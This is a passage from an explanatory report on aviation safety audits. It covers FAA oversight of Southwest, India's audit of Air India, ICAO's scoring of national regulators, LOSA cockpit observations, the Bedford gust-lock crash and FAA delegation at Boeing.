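- In November 2018, after an FAA inspector recommended a quick visual check, Southwest examined 32 of the aircraft overnight and found nothing wrong.
- By December 2018, a full review of the paperwork had turned up 360 major repairs that nobody at the airline or the FAA had known about.
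- By October 2019, Southwest had inspected 39 aircraft thoroughly and found undocumented, non-conforming or unverifiable repairs on 24 of them.

A check that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would probably have found a fault that was there. A quick look at the outside of an aircraft is unlikely to reveal a bad repair under the skin, so anyone who saw only the overnight checks would have thought the fleet was sound.

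The FAA let Southwest keep flying the aircraft while the work went on, originally until July 2020. The principal maintenance inspector justified this by saying that the airline had reviewed the issues it considered riskiest and found no further discrepancies. The Inspector General counted more than 150,000 Southwest flights on the 24 defective aircraft, carrying up to 17.2 million passengers. The Inspector General objected that nobody knew what condition the aircraft were in, so nobody had good grounds for rating the risk as low, but did not claim that any of the repairs had caused an accident.

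### Risk assessments that inspectors did not read

In both cases the FAA relied on Southwest's risk assessments but had given its inspectors no guidance on how to evaluate them. Senior FAA managers told the Inspector General that the agency had rushed the training to meet regulatory deadlines, and that the local office was not ready to oversee an SMS when it accepted Southwest's.

FAA inspectors approved a major change to Southwest's pilot training, covering stalls and bounced landings, without asking for the risk assessment, which Southwest had not done. Then in February 2019, a Southwest aircraft with 146 passengers struck the runway with both wings while trying to land in gusty winds in Connecticut. The FAA investigated and suggested that the airline consider including gusts in its wind limits. It did not know that Southwest had already concluded in a risk assessment that factors such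 as gusting crosswinds and wind shear were not hazards.

An inspector who only checked that a risk assessment existed would have caught the first problem but not the second. To catch the second, an inspector has to read the assessment and disagree with it, which takes expertise and a willingness to argue with the airline.

The Inspector General also interviewed 46 FAA staff who oversaw the airline, and 28 of them raised concerns about its safety culture. One said that whatever Southwest puts on paper "never seems to get done the way they wrote it". These concerns are opinions from an office that had poor relations with the airline, and they are weaker evidence than the repair records. But the inspectors had seen Southwest's daily work more closely than almost anyone else outside the company. When Southwest applied to fly to Hawaii, FAA managers said that they could not consider such concerns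 because the airline met the technical requirements.

### How the FAA and Southwest replied

The FAA accepted all 11 recommendations and agreed that its Southwest office had not always followed FAA guidance. It had already replaced the office's leaders in June 2019 and stopped Southwest from doing its own conformity inspections. It brought forward the deadline for the used aircraft and said it would ground any that had not been inspected and repaired by 31 January 2020. By early January, Southwest had completed this work on 67 aircraft and found 106 repairs to primary structure that it had to remove and replace. The records had included 88 of these repairs all along, but the work did not meet the standard.

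The FAA conceded less about the weight errors. It said that miscounts had rarely affected an aircraft's loading significantly, and that a different FAA office, the one responsible for Alaska Airlines, had reviewed the matter in July 2018 and judged the approach appropriate. The Inspector General's figures show that the errors declined but continued for at least a year after that review. Inspectors did not target the problem until September and October 2019, when they completed 202 sets of questions on weight and balance alone. This led to a new compliance action.

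Southwest told Claims Journal that it had corrected the weight and data problems, and it rejected the remarks about its culture as unsubstantiated (*FAA's Oversight of Southwest Airlines Slammed by Watchdog*, 2020). Whistleblowers complained to the US Office of Special Counsel that FAA officials had knowingly let Southwest operate unsafely. The FAA later investigated but could not establish that mechanics had been pressured to sign off unfinished work, because the claims were very general and nobody supplied specific incidents. This finding counts for less than one from an outside inquiry would, because the FAA was investigating its own conduct.

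The Inspector General chose one airline and one FAA office to review because of warning signs, so the report does not show how common these failures are. But the lack of guidance on risk assessments affected the whole agency. The FAA promised to issue that guidance by September 2021, more than six years after it first required airlines to have an SMS.

### Air India's 51 findings

India's Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA) inspected Air India's main base from 1 to 3 July 2025, less than three weeks after the crash of flight 171, according to Babushahi's *DGCA flags 51 safety lapses in Air India operations* (2025). The Week's *Air India violations* (2025) reports that the team had ten DGCA inspectors and four other auditors.

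DGCA auditors recorded 51 findings in the regulator's annual audit of Air India, which was not part of the crash investigation. Seven were Level I, the serious grade. Republic World's *Not 1 or 2! DGCA Flags 51 Safety Lapses In Air India* (2025) gives deadlines of 30 July for these and 23 August for the other 44. Another website puts the total at about 100 observations, also with seven at Level I. The findings included inadequate training for some pilots, unapproved simulators and a poor rostering system, according to the Reuters account in Dawn's *Air India audit finds 51 safety lapses*.

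The 51 problems that auditors found at Air India after flight 171 crashed do not by themselves explain the crash. The auditors were comparing the airline's general practice with the rules, and they could have written the same report if the flight had landed safely. Airlinergs' *Air India cited for 51 safety violations in annual aviation audit* gives 57 findings for Alliance Air, a regional carrier, 23 for IndiGo, the country's largest airline, and 14 for SpiceJet. Alliance Air had more findings than Air India but no such crash. The totals are also hard to compare, since they depend on what the auditors covered and how they divided up the problems they found.

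Auditors may also look harder at an airline that has just had a crash, and so find more lapses. Findings would then correlate with crashes even if none of the lapses had contributed to one.

To show that inadequate training helped cause the crash, investigators would have to establish that this crew had missed the relevant training, that the situation on the flight called for it, and that a properly trained crew would probably have acted differently. A finding that some of the airline's pilots had training gaps can help investigators decide where to look, but it doesn't establish any of this. Even if the July audit had found no training problems, this crew could still have missed training, because the auditors checked only a sample of pilots' files and might not have checked theirs.

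The findings are more useful for Air India's future flights than for understanding flight 171, because the airline can still correct the problems the auditors found.

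## How national regulators are audited: the ICAO programme

Through its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme, launched in 1999, ICAO audits national aviation regulators, including the Indian regulator that recorded the 51 findings at Air India. By the end of 2024, ICAO had audited 187 of its 193 member states, according to its *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024.

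A full audit usually takes about two weeks. ICAO carried out 36 in those three years, along with a few narrower ones. At that rate, auditing all its members would take about 16 years. Under an earlier version of the programme, ICAO audited states once every six years (Werfelman, 2012, *Monitoring Safety*). It now monitors states between audits and updates their scores when they correct findings, so a current score can combine an old audit with recent corrections.

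### What the auditors ask

ICAO's auditors work through a list of protocol questions. The 2020 edition, which they used throughout 2022–2024, has 790 questions. Each question concerns one of eight critical elements, which are the things ICAO says a state needs to oversee aviation, and one of eight audit areas: legislation, organisation, personnel licensing, aircraft operations, airworthiness, accident investigation, air navigation services and aerodromes. The last two columns of the table give the average percentage of satisfactory answers across 159 states.

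| Critical element | What the state needs | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legislation | An aviation law, including a right of access for inspectors | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| 2. Regulations | Detailed rules that conform to the ICAO annexes | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| 3. State system | An authority with enough staff and money | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| 4. Qualified personnel | Minimum qualifications and training for technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 |
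| 5. Guidance and tools | Procedures and equipment for inspectors, guidance for companies | 63.8 | 71.7 |
| 6. Licensing and certification | Checks on people and companies before they start work | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| 7. Surveillance | Continuing inspections and audits afterwards | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | Timely correction of problems, by enforcement if necessary | 55.1 | 57.1 |

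The state must provide evidence that it complies. If ICAO cannot obtain enough, it issues a finding and marks the audit question "not satisfactory". Once the state has corrected the problem, ICAO validates the correction by sending a team or reviewing documents at its headquarters. These document reviews are mostly limited to questions about laws, regulations, policies and procedures. A state can therefore clear a finding about a missing regulation by sending ICAO the new text, but it will usually have to wait for a visit to clear one about not inspecting its airlines.

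ICAO issues a significant safety concern for the most urgent problems, when a state lets the holder of a licence, certificate or other approval use it without meeting the minimum requirements, and this creates an immediate risk to international aviation. ICAO says the concern means that the state's oversight is deficient, but not necessarily that a particular airline or airport is.

A new edition of the questions applies to audits starting after 1 July 2025. It adds a ninth area for the state safety programme, which is roughly an SMS for a whole country, and puts questions about companies' SMSs into the existing areas. ICAO had graded some state programmes by maturity, much as EASA grades management systems, and had done seven such assessments by the end of 2023. For consistency, it has returned to ratings of "satisfactory" or "not satisfactory", though it wants auditors to consider performance.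 ICAO planned to test the new safety management questions in 2025 before deciding when they would take effect.

### One mark per question

ICAO summarises the answers as effective implementation (EI):

EI = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100.

A state's effective implementation (EI) score excludes questions that do not apply, such as those on aircraft design in a country that designs no aircraft. A state with 480 satisfactory answers out of 700 applicable questions has an EI of 480 ÷ 700 × 100 ≈ 68.6%.

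Each question in this example is worth 1/700 of the total, or 0.14 points, whatever it is about. A state loses 0.14 points if it has no procedure for amending its regulations, and 0.14 points if it does not carry out the inspections of airlines that a question on surveillance calls for. (A state that inspected nobody would lose more than that, because ICAO asks about surveillance in several areas.)

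Suppose two states each fail 220 of the 700 questions. One has excellent laws and manuals but few inspectors in the field, so its failures are in surveillance and enforcement. The other has outdated regulations and incomplete manuals, but its inspectors visit every airline and make sure faults get fixed. Both score 68.6%, though passengers are probably safer in the second.

ICAO has partly fixed this by calculating two further scores. One covers only elements 6 to 8, which concern implementation, and the other covers priority questions, where failures have a significant impact on operational safety. Member states can see both scores on an online dashboard. ICAO's public viewer breaks the score down by technical area instead, so a passenger can look up a country's result for aircraft operations but cannot tell whether it lost marks on paperwork or on inspections.

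### Better laws, weak follow-up

The average EI rose from 62.47% in 2014 to 68.67% in 2024. Most of the improvement was in setting up oversight systems rather than using them, with the first five elements rising by an average of 9.6 points and the last three by 3.7. Resolution of safety issues, already one of the lowest-scoring elements, rose by only two points.

The contrast is sharper in some regions. In 2024, states in western and central Africa averaged 82.6% for legislation, close to the 84.5% average for states in Europe and the North Atlantic. But for resolving safety issues, the African states averaged 35.7%, compared with 70.5% for the European and North Atlantic states.

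A government can adapt another country's regulations fairly quickly, but it has to pay inspectors every year. ICAO reports that 45% of states cannot be sure of recruiting and keeping enough qualified technical staff, partly because the industry pays more. The same proportion have not fully set up a comprehensive programme for checking their airlines, and about 40% have no working procedure for escalating penalties when an airline fails to correct a fault.

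The large rise in scores for the fourth element, qualified personnel, is more encouraging, because better-qualified inspectors should eventually do better inspections. But a state can also raise this score by setting qualification requirements and keeping training records, and more than 55% of states had still not fully carried out their training plans for the inspectors who oversee airlines.

States also have a reason to write documents to satisfy the auditors. ICAO has set targets in its global safety plan for the number of states reaching a given EI. In air navigation services, its auditors found that regulators often write technical guidance that mirrors the protocol questions instead of telling inspectors what to verify and how. Such guidance may help a state in its next audit but be of little use to an inspector in a control tower.

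### When scores go up and down

ICAO compared each state's latest audit with the one before it and found 89 cases to examine. In 50 the score rose, by an average of 20.76 points, and in 39 it fell, by an average of 15.34. The overall average was therefore

(50 × 20.76 − 39 × 15.34) ÷ 89 ≈ +4.94 points.

ICAO's data only weakly support its conclusion that states tend to improve with every new audit. If each score were as likely to fall as to rise, there would be about a one-in-seven chance of at least 50 of the 89 scores rising. ICAO's distribution of the changes implies a standard deviation of roughly 23 points, so the 95% interval for the average change runs from about zero to ten points. States probably improved somewhat, but the improvement may have been very small.

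The size of the individual swings is more striking. In 47 of the 89 cases the score moved by about 15 points or more, which on 700 questions means a net change of at least 100 answers. Some of these changes must be real. A small regulator can lose much of its ability to inspect airlines when a few experienced people leave, and a government that hires and trains new staff can recover it. But several other things also change between audits:

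- ICAO revises the questions and the standards behind them.
- Different auditors may judge the same evidence differently. ICAO had 114 on its roster at the end of 2024 and relies on states to lend it experts.
- A state that knows the questions better can present better evidence for the same work.
- ICAO takes previous results into account when choosing whom to audit. If it returns sooner to states that scored unusually badly, some will improve simply because their first result was unlucky.

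Validation visits also complicate the comparison, because they concentrate on questions a state has failed and so mostly raise its score, while a full audit rechecks questions it has passed. ICAO does not make clear whether its "previous" score includes gains from validations. If it does, some of the 39 falls may be corrections of scores that had become too high.

ICAO could measure part of this error by sending two teams to audit the same state independently within a few weeks. A 15-point fall would be alarming if the two teams' scores differed by two points, but would mean much less if they differed by ten. ICAO's report contains no such comparison.

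### Do higher scores mean fewer accidents?

A chart in ICAO's report compares the actual number of fatal accidents each year from 1975 to 2024 with a projection, which multiplies the lowest accident rate of 1975–1999 by each year's traffic. Actual accidents are far below the projection in recent years, which ICAO credits to the audit programme together with other factors, including better technology.

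The projection assumes that without these efforts the accident rate would never have fallen below its lowest earlier level, so it is less cautious than it seems. Suppose the rate had been falling by 4% a year before 1999 and kept falling at that pace afterwards, with the audits contributing nothing. After 25 years it would be 0.96²⁵ ≈ 0.36 of its starting level, and a chart like ICAO's would show 64% fewer accidents than projected. The chart has no comparison group of states without audits, but ICAO could have roughly compared states it audited early with similar states it audited later.

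ICAO classes EI as a "predictive or leading" indicator, while acknowledging that the questions cover only a sample of its standards. In a 2011 safety report it went further and wrote that EI "was shown to correlate with accident rates", as Werfelman quotes it. A correlation is plausible, but Africa may account for much of it. In 2010 airlines there had 16.8 accidents per million departures, compared with 3.1 in Asia and 3.3 in Europe, and African states also had some of the lowest scores for surveillance in 2014. Elsewhere the pattern is fainter: Asia's accident rate was no worse than Europe's, though the Asia-Pacific states scored about 15 points lower on surveillance. (The years and regional boundaries do not match exactly, so this is only a rough check.)

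Independent researchers have tested the link more carefully. Spence (2013), in *International Standardization Compliance in Aviation*, a master's thesis at Purdue University, compared states' compliance with ICAO standards with their fatality rates. States with higher compliance had lower rates, and the result was statistically significant regardless of a state's wealth or the size of its commercial operations. In the journal version, Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues (2015) used a negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary more than chance alone would produce. Aviation deaths can vary this way, since a country may have none for ten years and then 200 in a day. They again found a relationship between compliance and fatalities, and national income and population were also associated with fatality rates.

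These studies are better evidence than the chart because they compare states and take account of wealth. They support using EI to judge which countries are likely to have safer aviation, but they do not show that a country becomes safer by raising its score. As with the IOSA registry, a capable government may explain both the better audit result and the better safety record, even among equally rich countries. A stronger test would compare changes in accident rates between states whose scores rise and states whose scores stay the same. The large swings in scores between repeat audits would help with such a test.

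### Pakistan's pilot licences

A Pakistan International Airlines aircraft crashed in Karachi in May 2020, killing at least 97 people. The next month, the aviation minister told parliament that 30% of the country's 860 active pilots had fake licences (The Express Tribune, *Pakistan achieves 75% aviation safety score*, 2021). Officials accused 262 pilots of having someone else sit their exams (Gulf Today, *Pak airlines likely to start EU America operations after clearing ICAO safety*, 2022). The criminal investigation covered 50 pilots and five civil aviation officials (The Express Tribune, *UN aviation agency advises Pakistan to suspend issuance of new pilot licences*). None of this evidence shows that a fake licence caused the crash.

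On 18 September 2020, ICAO issued a significant safety concern about Pakistan's licensing system, according to the airline news service ch-aviation. Almost a year later, with the concern still open, The Express Tribune reported that Pakistan was among the countries scoring above 75% in ICAO's report for 2020. Someone who looked only at the percentage would have thought Pakistan's oversight was better than average, even though ICAO did not trust how it licensed pilots.

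The available dates do not show whether ICAO's auditors missed the cheating or visited before it began. Pakistan's score predates a full audit that ICAO postponed because of the pandemic, but the newspaper does not give the score's date. *Revamping of Regulatory Oversight System in Pakistan* (2022), Pakistan's paper to ICAO, dates the first reports of exam anomalies to 2018. Even if the auditors had known about the cheating, the score might have changed little, because failing ten more of the 700 questions would have lowered it by only 1.4 points.

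ICAO finally audited Pakistan from 29 November to 10 December 2021. By then the regulator had separated examining from licensing, introduced a new computerised exam system and outsourced its flight crew exams to the international arm of the UK regulator. ICAO declared the concern resolved in a letter of 4 January 2022, which the news site ProPakistani quotes. Pakistan's new score was 72.31%, lower than its score while the concern was open.

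The score then changed twice more, as Pakistan reports in *Experience Sharing by Pakistan in Aerodrome Ground Aids (AGA) Area* (2025). It fell to 70.39% because ICAO moved from the 2017 edition of the questions to the 2020 edition. It rose to 84.41% in June 2024, when a validation team reviewed 180 questions and changed 98 of them to satisfactory. These figures are consistent with 492 satisfactory answers out of 699 before the review and 590 after it.

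Pakistan had prepared thoroughly for the audit. In November 2023 a team from ICAO's regional office spent five days there explaining what the audit questions meant and showing examples of evidence from other states. The regulator also made changes that could prevent accidents, such as publishing guidance on keeping birds and other wildlife away from aircraft at airports. The score does not show how much of the 14-point rise came from changes like this and how much came from better evidence of work Pakistan was already doing.

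## What observers and flight recorders show about following procedures

The audits described so far rely mostly on documents, records and interviews. Cockpit observers and flight recorder data give an airline better evidence of whether its pilots follow procedures on ordinary flights.

### An audit that grades nobody

In 1994 Delta Air Lines wanted to know whether its pilots were using the lessons of a new teamwork course. Examiners already checked the pilots in simulators and on flights, but people who know they are being graded may not behave as they usually do. So the airline and the University of Texas sent observers to ride in the cockpit's spare seat, promised the pilots that the flights were not tests, and had the data sent straight to the university.

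*Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)* (Klinect, Murray and colleagues, 2003) describes how this grew into the Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), which Continental Airlines first used in its present form in 1996. ICAO later published a manual on it. The FAA's guidance to airlines, *AC 120-90* (2006), treats confidentiality and protection from punishment as fundamental to the method.

Observers don't record names, dates or flight numbers. A crew can refuse to be observed without giving a reason, and if many crews refuse, the airline should suspend the audit. Management and the pilots' association sign an agreement not to use the results for discipline. Most observers are ordinary pilots from the same airline, who train for five days and may spend three or four hours writing up one flight. By 2003 observers had covered more than 2,200 flights, and the audit's developers knew of no airline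 that had disciplined a pilot over anything the observers saw.

Observers record threats, errors and how the crew handled them. A threat is a complication the crew did not create, such as a thunderstorm or a difficult instruction from air traffic control. An error is the crew's own. The observer notes whether each error led to another, or to an "undesired aircraft state" such as the wrong speed or height. Afterwards, a panel from the airline compares every recorded error with the written procedures and removes any that were recorded by mistake, such as a missed callout that no procedure requires. LOSA therefore compares what crews do with what the procedures say, whereas most audits compare one document with another.

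Some errors are deliberate. Observers cannot know for certain what a crew intended, so they class an error as intentional if the crew openly discuss breaking the procedure or make the same omission several times.

### Deliberate deviations on half of all flights

By 2013 the LOSA archive held more than 20,000 observations from over 70 airlines. *Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013), an article for the Flight Safety Foundation, reports James Klinect's finding from the archive that crews deliberately broke at least one procedure on 49% of flights. Typically they left out an altitude callout or ran through a checklist from memory. *What Intentional Non-Compliance Tells Us About System Safety* (Cord and Powell, 2024) reports at least one deliberate deviation on 40% of flights in the US Air Force's Air Mobility Command, based on 700 observations between 2019 and 2023. The true rates are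 probably higher, because even pilots who trust the observer know that somebody is watching.

Most of these deviations did no visible harm. About 20% had a bad outcome in LOSA's sense, such as a further error. (Klinect first described this as the share that crews responded to incorrectly, but later clarified that it counts outcomes, whatever the crew did.)

Crews who deviated also made more mistakes that they did not intend:

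| Deliberate deviations on the flight | Average number of unintentional errors |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1 |
| One | 3.9 |
| Two or more | 7.5 |

The three groups faced about the same number of threats, so the crews who deviated were probably not just having harder flights. But the table does not show that breaking one procedure causes other errors, since a careless or badly trained crew would do more of both. The coding may also exaggerate the link, because observers count a repeated omission as deliberate, which makes a crew with many slips more likely to end up in the lower rows. Either way, the pattern is useful to an airline because it suggests that a crew that skips even a trivial callout is worth watching.

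### The crash at Bedford

On the evening of 31 May 2014, a Gulfstream G-IV business jet failed to lift off from Hanscom Field in Bedford, Massachusetts. It ran off the end of the runway into a ravine and caught fire, and all seven people on board died. According to *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015), the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the pilots had forgotten to release the gust lock, which holds the elevators, ailerons and rudder still while the aircraft is parked so that wind cannot damage them.

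The crew did not do the checklist step that would have exposed the mistake. After starting the engines, one of the pilots is supposed to move each control from stop to stop to confirm that it is free. During the take-off the throttles jammed partway forward, and the captain engaged the autothrottle, which pushed them a little further. When he tried to raise the nose, the controls would not move. He said "lock is on" seven times. The aircraft could still have stopped on the pavement if the crew had abandoned the take-off within about 11 seconds of the first call. They began braking after about 10 seconds but left the power on for another four.

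The aircraft's quick access recorder, which stores flight data on a removable card, held records of the previous 175 take-offs, all made by the same two pilots over nine months. The pilots had made a complete control check before two of these take-offs and a partial check before 16. Before the other 157, they had not fully tested any of the controls.

The operator, SK Travel, had one aircraft and three employees. It had passed two safety audits against the International Standard for Business Aircraft Operations (IS-BAO), a voluntary industry code. In July 2010 an outside auditor found that the company met stage 1, which requires a basic safety management system. In May 2012 it met stage 2, which requires showing that the system is effective. The second auditor wrote that "best practices are consistently employed in all facets of the program".

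The auditor had not seen the pilots fly, because the company had no flights scheduled during the audit. Evidence that they used checklists properly came from their annual simulator checks. Under the company's manual, pilots had to complete every checklist and could be dismissed for wilfully ignoring procedures. But the chief pilot, who was responsible for enforcing these rules, was one of the two pilots who ignored them.

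The auditor may have been right about the pilots in 2012. The recorder data start 15 months later, and a pilot who had flown with the captain several years before the crash said the captain did a full control check every time, though from memory. Perhaps the captain was more careful with a stranger. The NTSB thinks it more likely that the two pilots' habits slipped gradually, which it calls procedural drift. A check that never finds a problem starts to seem pointless, and when two pilots fly almost entirely with each other, no new colleague is there to ask why they skipped it.

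Albright (2015), a pilot and instructor, argues that there is no substitute for watching crews on real flights. The NTSB is less confident that an auditor on board would have found the problem, since the pilots might have flown differently while being watched. They knew the procedures, having passed simulator training eight months before the crash. The data card would have been much better evidence than an interview or an observed flight, but SK Travel had no programme for reading it.

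### What the NTSB wanted auditors to do

The NTSB concluded that the audits had not done enough to encourage good use of checklists. IS-BAO had not required operators to specify how pilots should run a checklist. The NTSB recommended that the International Business Aviation Council, which runs the standard, make auditors verify that operators follow best practice, including having one pilot read each item aloud and the other confirm it after checking it.

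This was a real gap, but IS-BAO auditors will not find crews like this one if they fill it only by reading manuals. SK Travel already had a written rule requiring the control check, and the NTSB acknowledges that a better policy would not have guaranteed compliance.

In its other, more promising recommendation on procedures, it asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA) to use flight data to find out how often crews skip the check. NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) covers 143,756 flights from 2013 to 2015 by 379 aircraft of more than 30 types.

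| Control check before take-off | Bedford crew, previous 175 take-offs | NBAA's 143,756 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1% | 82.3% |
| Partial | 9% | 15.6% |
| None | 90% | 2.0% |

The Bedford crew were an extreme case, but incomplete checks were common. Testing any one of the three controls would have exposed the gust lock, because it holds all of them. But a partial check can miss a fault in a control that the pilot did not test.

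The 2% could mean that every crew skips the check on one flight in 50, or that one crew in 50 always skips it. NBAA published only averages, which don't distinguish between the two. The industry would need to reduce ordinary forgetfulness in the first case and find a few crews in the second. The sample is also unusual, because only about 1% of business operators monitored their flight data, and crews elsewhere may well skip the check more often.

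News of the crash had little lasting effect. The share of flights with no check fell from an average of 2.80% before the crash to 1.47% after the NTSB's preliminary report, but rose back to about 2% by the end of 2015. Part of the fall may be unrelated to the crash, since the rate had already peaked at 6.29% in January 2013. The rate of partial checks hardly changed.

Gulfstream had designed an interlock to keep the aircraft from picking up any real speed if the pilots left the gust lock on. It was meant to stop the throttles from moving more than 6 degrees, but when investigators tested nine other G-IVs, the throttles moved three to four times that far. The FAA, like the auditor, had checked documents, approving the design after reviewing engineering drawings and without requiring a test on an aircraft. When the NTSB asked Gulfstream how the system warned pilots that the lock was on, the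 company listed the control check as one of the protections, so the safety of the design partly depended on a step that this crew almost never completed.

### Unstable approaches

An approach is stable if the aircraft is lined up with the runway, at the right speed and descending at the right rate. LOSA applies this test to the last 1,000 feet of the descent in cloud and the last 500 feet in clear weather. The speed, for example, must be between 5 knots below the target and 10 knots above it. If the approach is unstable, most airlines require the crew to go around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away.

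Crews hardly ever go around after an unstable approach. The NTSB cites a 2011 paper by J. Burin, presented at a Flight Safety Foundation seminar, in which airlines' flight data showed that crews continued 97% of unstable approaches to a landing. Werfelman reports that LOSA observers recorded an unstable approach on 4% of flights in their archive. Of these, 87% landed uneventfully, 10% landed long, short or well off the centreline, and only 3% went around.

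Klinect gave no figure for the share that ended in an accident, but worldwide accident rates put a rough ceiling on it. If 4% of approaches are unstable and crews continue 97% of them, a million flights include 38,800 unstable approaches that crews continue to a landing. IATA's average for 2021–2025 was 1.27 accidents of all kinds per million flights. Even if every one of those accidents had followed an unstable approach, the share ending in an accident would be only

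1.27 ÷ 38,800 ≈ 1 in 30,600.

The real figure must be lower, since many accidents happen during take-off or on the ground.

A pilot who makes 300 landings a year for 30 years will, at the average rate, have 360 unstable approaches. If the pilot continues every one, the chance of ever having an accident as a result is at most about 1.2%. So at least 98 out of 100 pilots who ignored the rule for their whole careers would retire without having had such an accident, and many would believe that the rule was too strict.

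Across the airline industry as a whole, however, crews would continue some 1.5 million unstable approaches a year, out of about 39 million flights. Suppose that one in 300,000 of those approaches ended in an accident, a tenth of the ceiling. That would be five accidents a year, out of a worldwide total of 51 in 2025. A rule that prevented most of them would be worth having, even though 299,999 of every 300,000 breaches ended without an accident.

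Whether the rule would prevent them depends on how dangerous it is to go around, since the crew must change course suddenly, close to the ground, in a manoeuvre they seldom fly. The LOSA data include far too few go-arounds to compare accident risks. If 4% of about 20,000 flights had unstable approaches, only about 24 of those approaches ended in a go-around. The 10% that landed badly are better evidence that the rule addresses a real danger, since an aircraft that lands long has less runway left to stop on. This evidence would be stronger if Klinect had given the same figure for stable approaches.

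Airlines can reduce unstable approaches without waiting for this to be resolved. Some airlines in the archive had rates below 1%. They typically required the aircraft to be stable by 1,500 feet, which gave crews more time to get the speed right, and they asked pilots who had flown unstable approaches what had happened. After its first LOSA, Continental trained all its pilots in managing errors and made other changes. Its second LOSA, in 2000, found 70% fewer approaches that failed the stability criteria, according to the airline's own manager of human factors training, quoted by Klinect and colleagues. There was no comparison airline, so some of the improvement may have had other causes.

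### Two views of procedures

In 2013 the safety researchers Hale and Borys reviewed two views of workplace rules, which Bjelle and Sydnes summarise in *Auditing Industrial Safety Management*. On the first view, managers and experts work out the safe way to do a job in advance, write it down, make sure people follow it, and treat any deviation as a fault to correct. On the second, rules are guidelines that skilled workers constantly adapt to circumstances the rule-writers could not foresee.

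Unstable approaches are a good argument for enforcing rules. Almost no pilots will ever have an accident from continuing one, so they cannot learn the danger from their own experience, though someone with data from millions of flights can. Rules also let strangers work together. Pilots at a large airline often meet for the first time shortly before a flight, and each needs to know what the other will do. Engineers also design aircraft assuming that crews will carry out certain checks.

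Improvisation can also fail in an emergency. Some G-IV pilots knew an unofficial way to free a stuck gust lock with the engines running, which was to briefly cut the hydraulic pressure to the controls. It worked when the aircraft was parked or taxiing slowly. The NTSB believes that one of the Bedford pilots tried it at about 150 knots, when moving the gust lock handle would have taken about 189 pounds of force, probably more than a pilot could exert. The attempt used up some of the time they had left to stop the aircraft.

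One argument for adapting procedures is that rules conflict. In one LOSA observation, air traffic control told the crew of a Boeing 777 to keep to 160 knots on the approach. The captain told the first officer to ignore this and slow down, so that the aircraft would be stable by 1,500 feet. He broke one rule to satisfy another, and the people who write procedures cannot anticipate every such conflict. Emergencies are even less predictable. In Bjelle and Sydnes's study of Norwegian industrial companies, one worker explained that some of what people needed to know about the safety system, such as who was good at what, "is not to be found in any document".

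Workers who expect to be punished for every deviation will also hide their deviations, so management will not learn which rules do not work. This is the best reason for LOSA's promise of confidentiality, and people on both sides of the argument can accept it.

Adaptation can look the same as neglect from outside. Bjelle and Sydnes interviewed ten employees at three companies and three auditors, and watched one auditor at work. They found that the companies relied largely on experience for emergency response while the auditors concentrated on paperwork, and concluded that this limits what the audits can achieve. But two of the three companies had no relevant emergency plan. One manager said his company was usually too busy to reassess its arrangements until an accident, a near miss or an audit forced it to. The auditors' attention to paperwork probably did some good at that company.

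Bjelle and Sydnes also assume that document audits suit organisations with formal, top-down rules, and that auditors need to observe work mainly where rules are looser. Bedford is a counterexample, because SK Travel's auditor called its manual "remarkably well-written and comprehensive" and the document audit was still misleading.

### When to change the worker and when to change the rule

When an airline finds a deviation, it should insist on the rule if the rule is practical to follow and guards against something too rare for workers to judge from experience. The control check is the clearest case. It takes little effort, most crews complete it, and a pilot who has skipped it 157 times without harm has learned nothing about what happens when the lock is still on. The airline should correct crews who skip the check, then use recorder data to see whether they have changed.

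If many competent people break the same rule for the same reason, the rule may be at fault. Cord and Powell suggest treating deliberate deviations as a sign of a flawed process. The partial checks NBAA found may be an example, since their rate stayed near 16% for three years across dozens of aircraft types, which is hard to explain by individual carelessness alone. NBAA mostly blames complacency and a lack of discipline, but it also found that manufacturers describe the check in different ways and asked them to make their requirements clearer.

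In *Safety Audits Differently*, an opinion piece, Hummerdal suggests that auditors ask people to describe a time when a procedure helped them or made the job harder, instead of asking whether the procedure exists. Pilots who thought the control check pointless might have said so to an auditor who asked this way. He offers no evidence that such audits work better, and people could still hide problems, so auditors would need to check the answers against recorder data or observed flights.

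Even when a rule is bad, crews should not privately replace it with their own. The captain of the 777 had a sensible aim, but he never told air traffic control that he was slowing down, and controllers rely on assigned speeds to keep aircraft apart. He should have told them that he could not comply. His airline would have reason to correct him for keeping quiet. If its other crews kept receiving speeds they could not safely fly, the airline would also have reason to raise the problem with the controllers.

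The causes of deviations therefore matter more than their number. Klinect found that about 30% of unstable approaches followed an identifiable threat, such as a challenging clearance or bad weather. The other 70% had no clear link to a threat, and he attributed them to poor hand-flying. An airline can reduce the first group by changing procedures or working with air traffic control, while the second calls for more hand-flying practice. Reminding all pilots of the go-around policy would do little about either cause.

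Klinect says that many airlines hand their LOSA results to departments that are already overloaded and "always fighting the latest crisis". He recommends a separate review board, made up mostly of ordinary pilots, to identify the problems and take solutions to management.

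## How audits missed the faults at Boeing

The FAA oversees aircraft manufacturers as well as airlines. It approves each new design, then audits the factories to check that the aircraft they build match the design. Both parts failed at Boeing. The FAA approved the 737 MAX without fully understanding software that contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. In 2023 a 737 MAX left the factory without four bolts that had been removed and not refitted. Boeing and the FAA had spent years closing findings about the procedure that should have ensured someone refitted them.

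### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

The FAA delegates some approvals to manufacturers' own staff, much as it relied on designees for Southwest's used aircraft. It introduced its current scheme for companies, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), in 2009, partly to reduce its own workload. DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) describes the scheme at Boeing, where employees carry out inspections for the FAA, rule on parts that don't match the approved design and, when the FAA allows it, issue airworthiness certificates for new aircraft.

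Delegation saves the government money and draws on Boeing's engineers, who know its aircraft in more detail than the FAA's staff can. But these engineers work for Boeing, which has aircraft to deliver. The FAA therefore requires Boeing to give them enough authority and time to do the delegated work without pressure from the rest of the company.

### What the FAA missed in the 737 MAX

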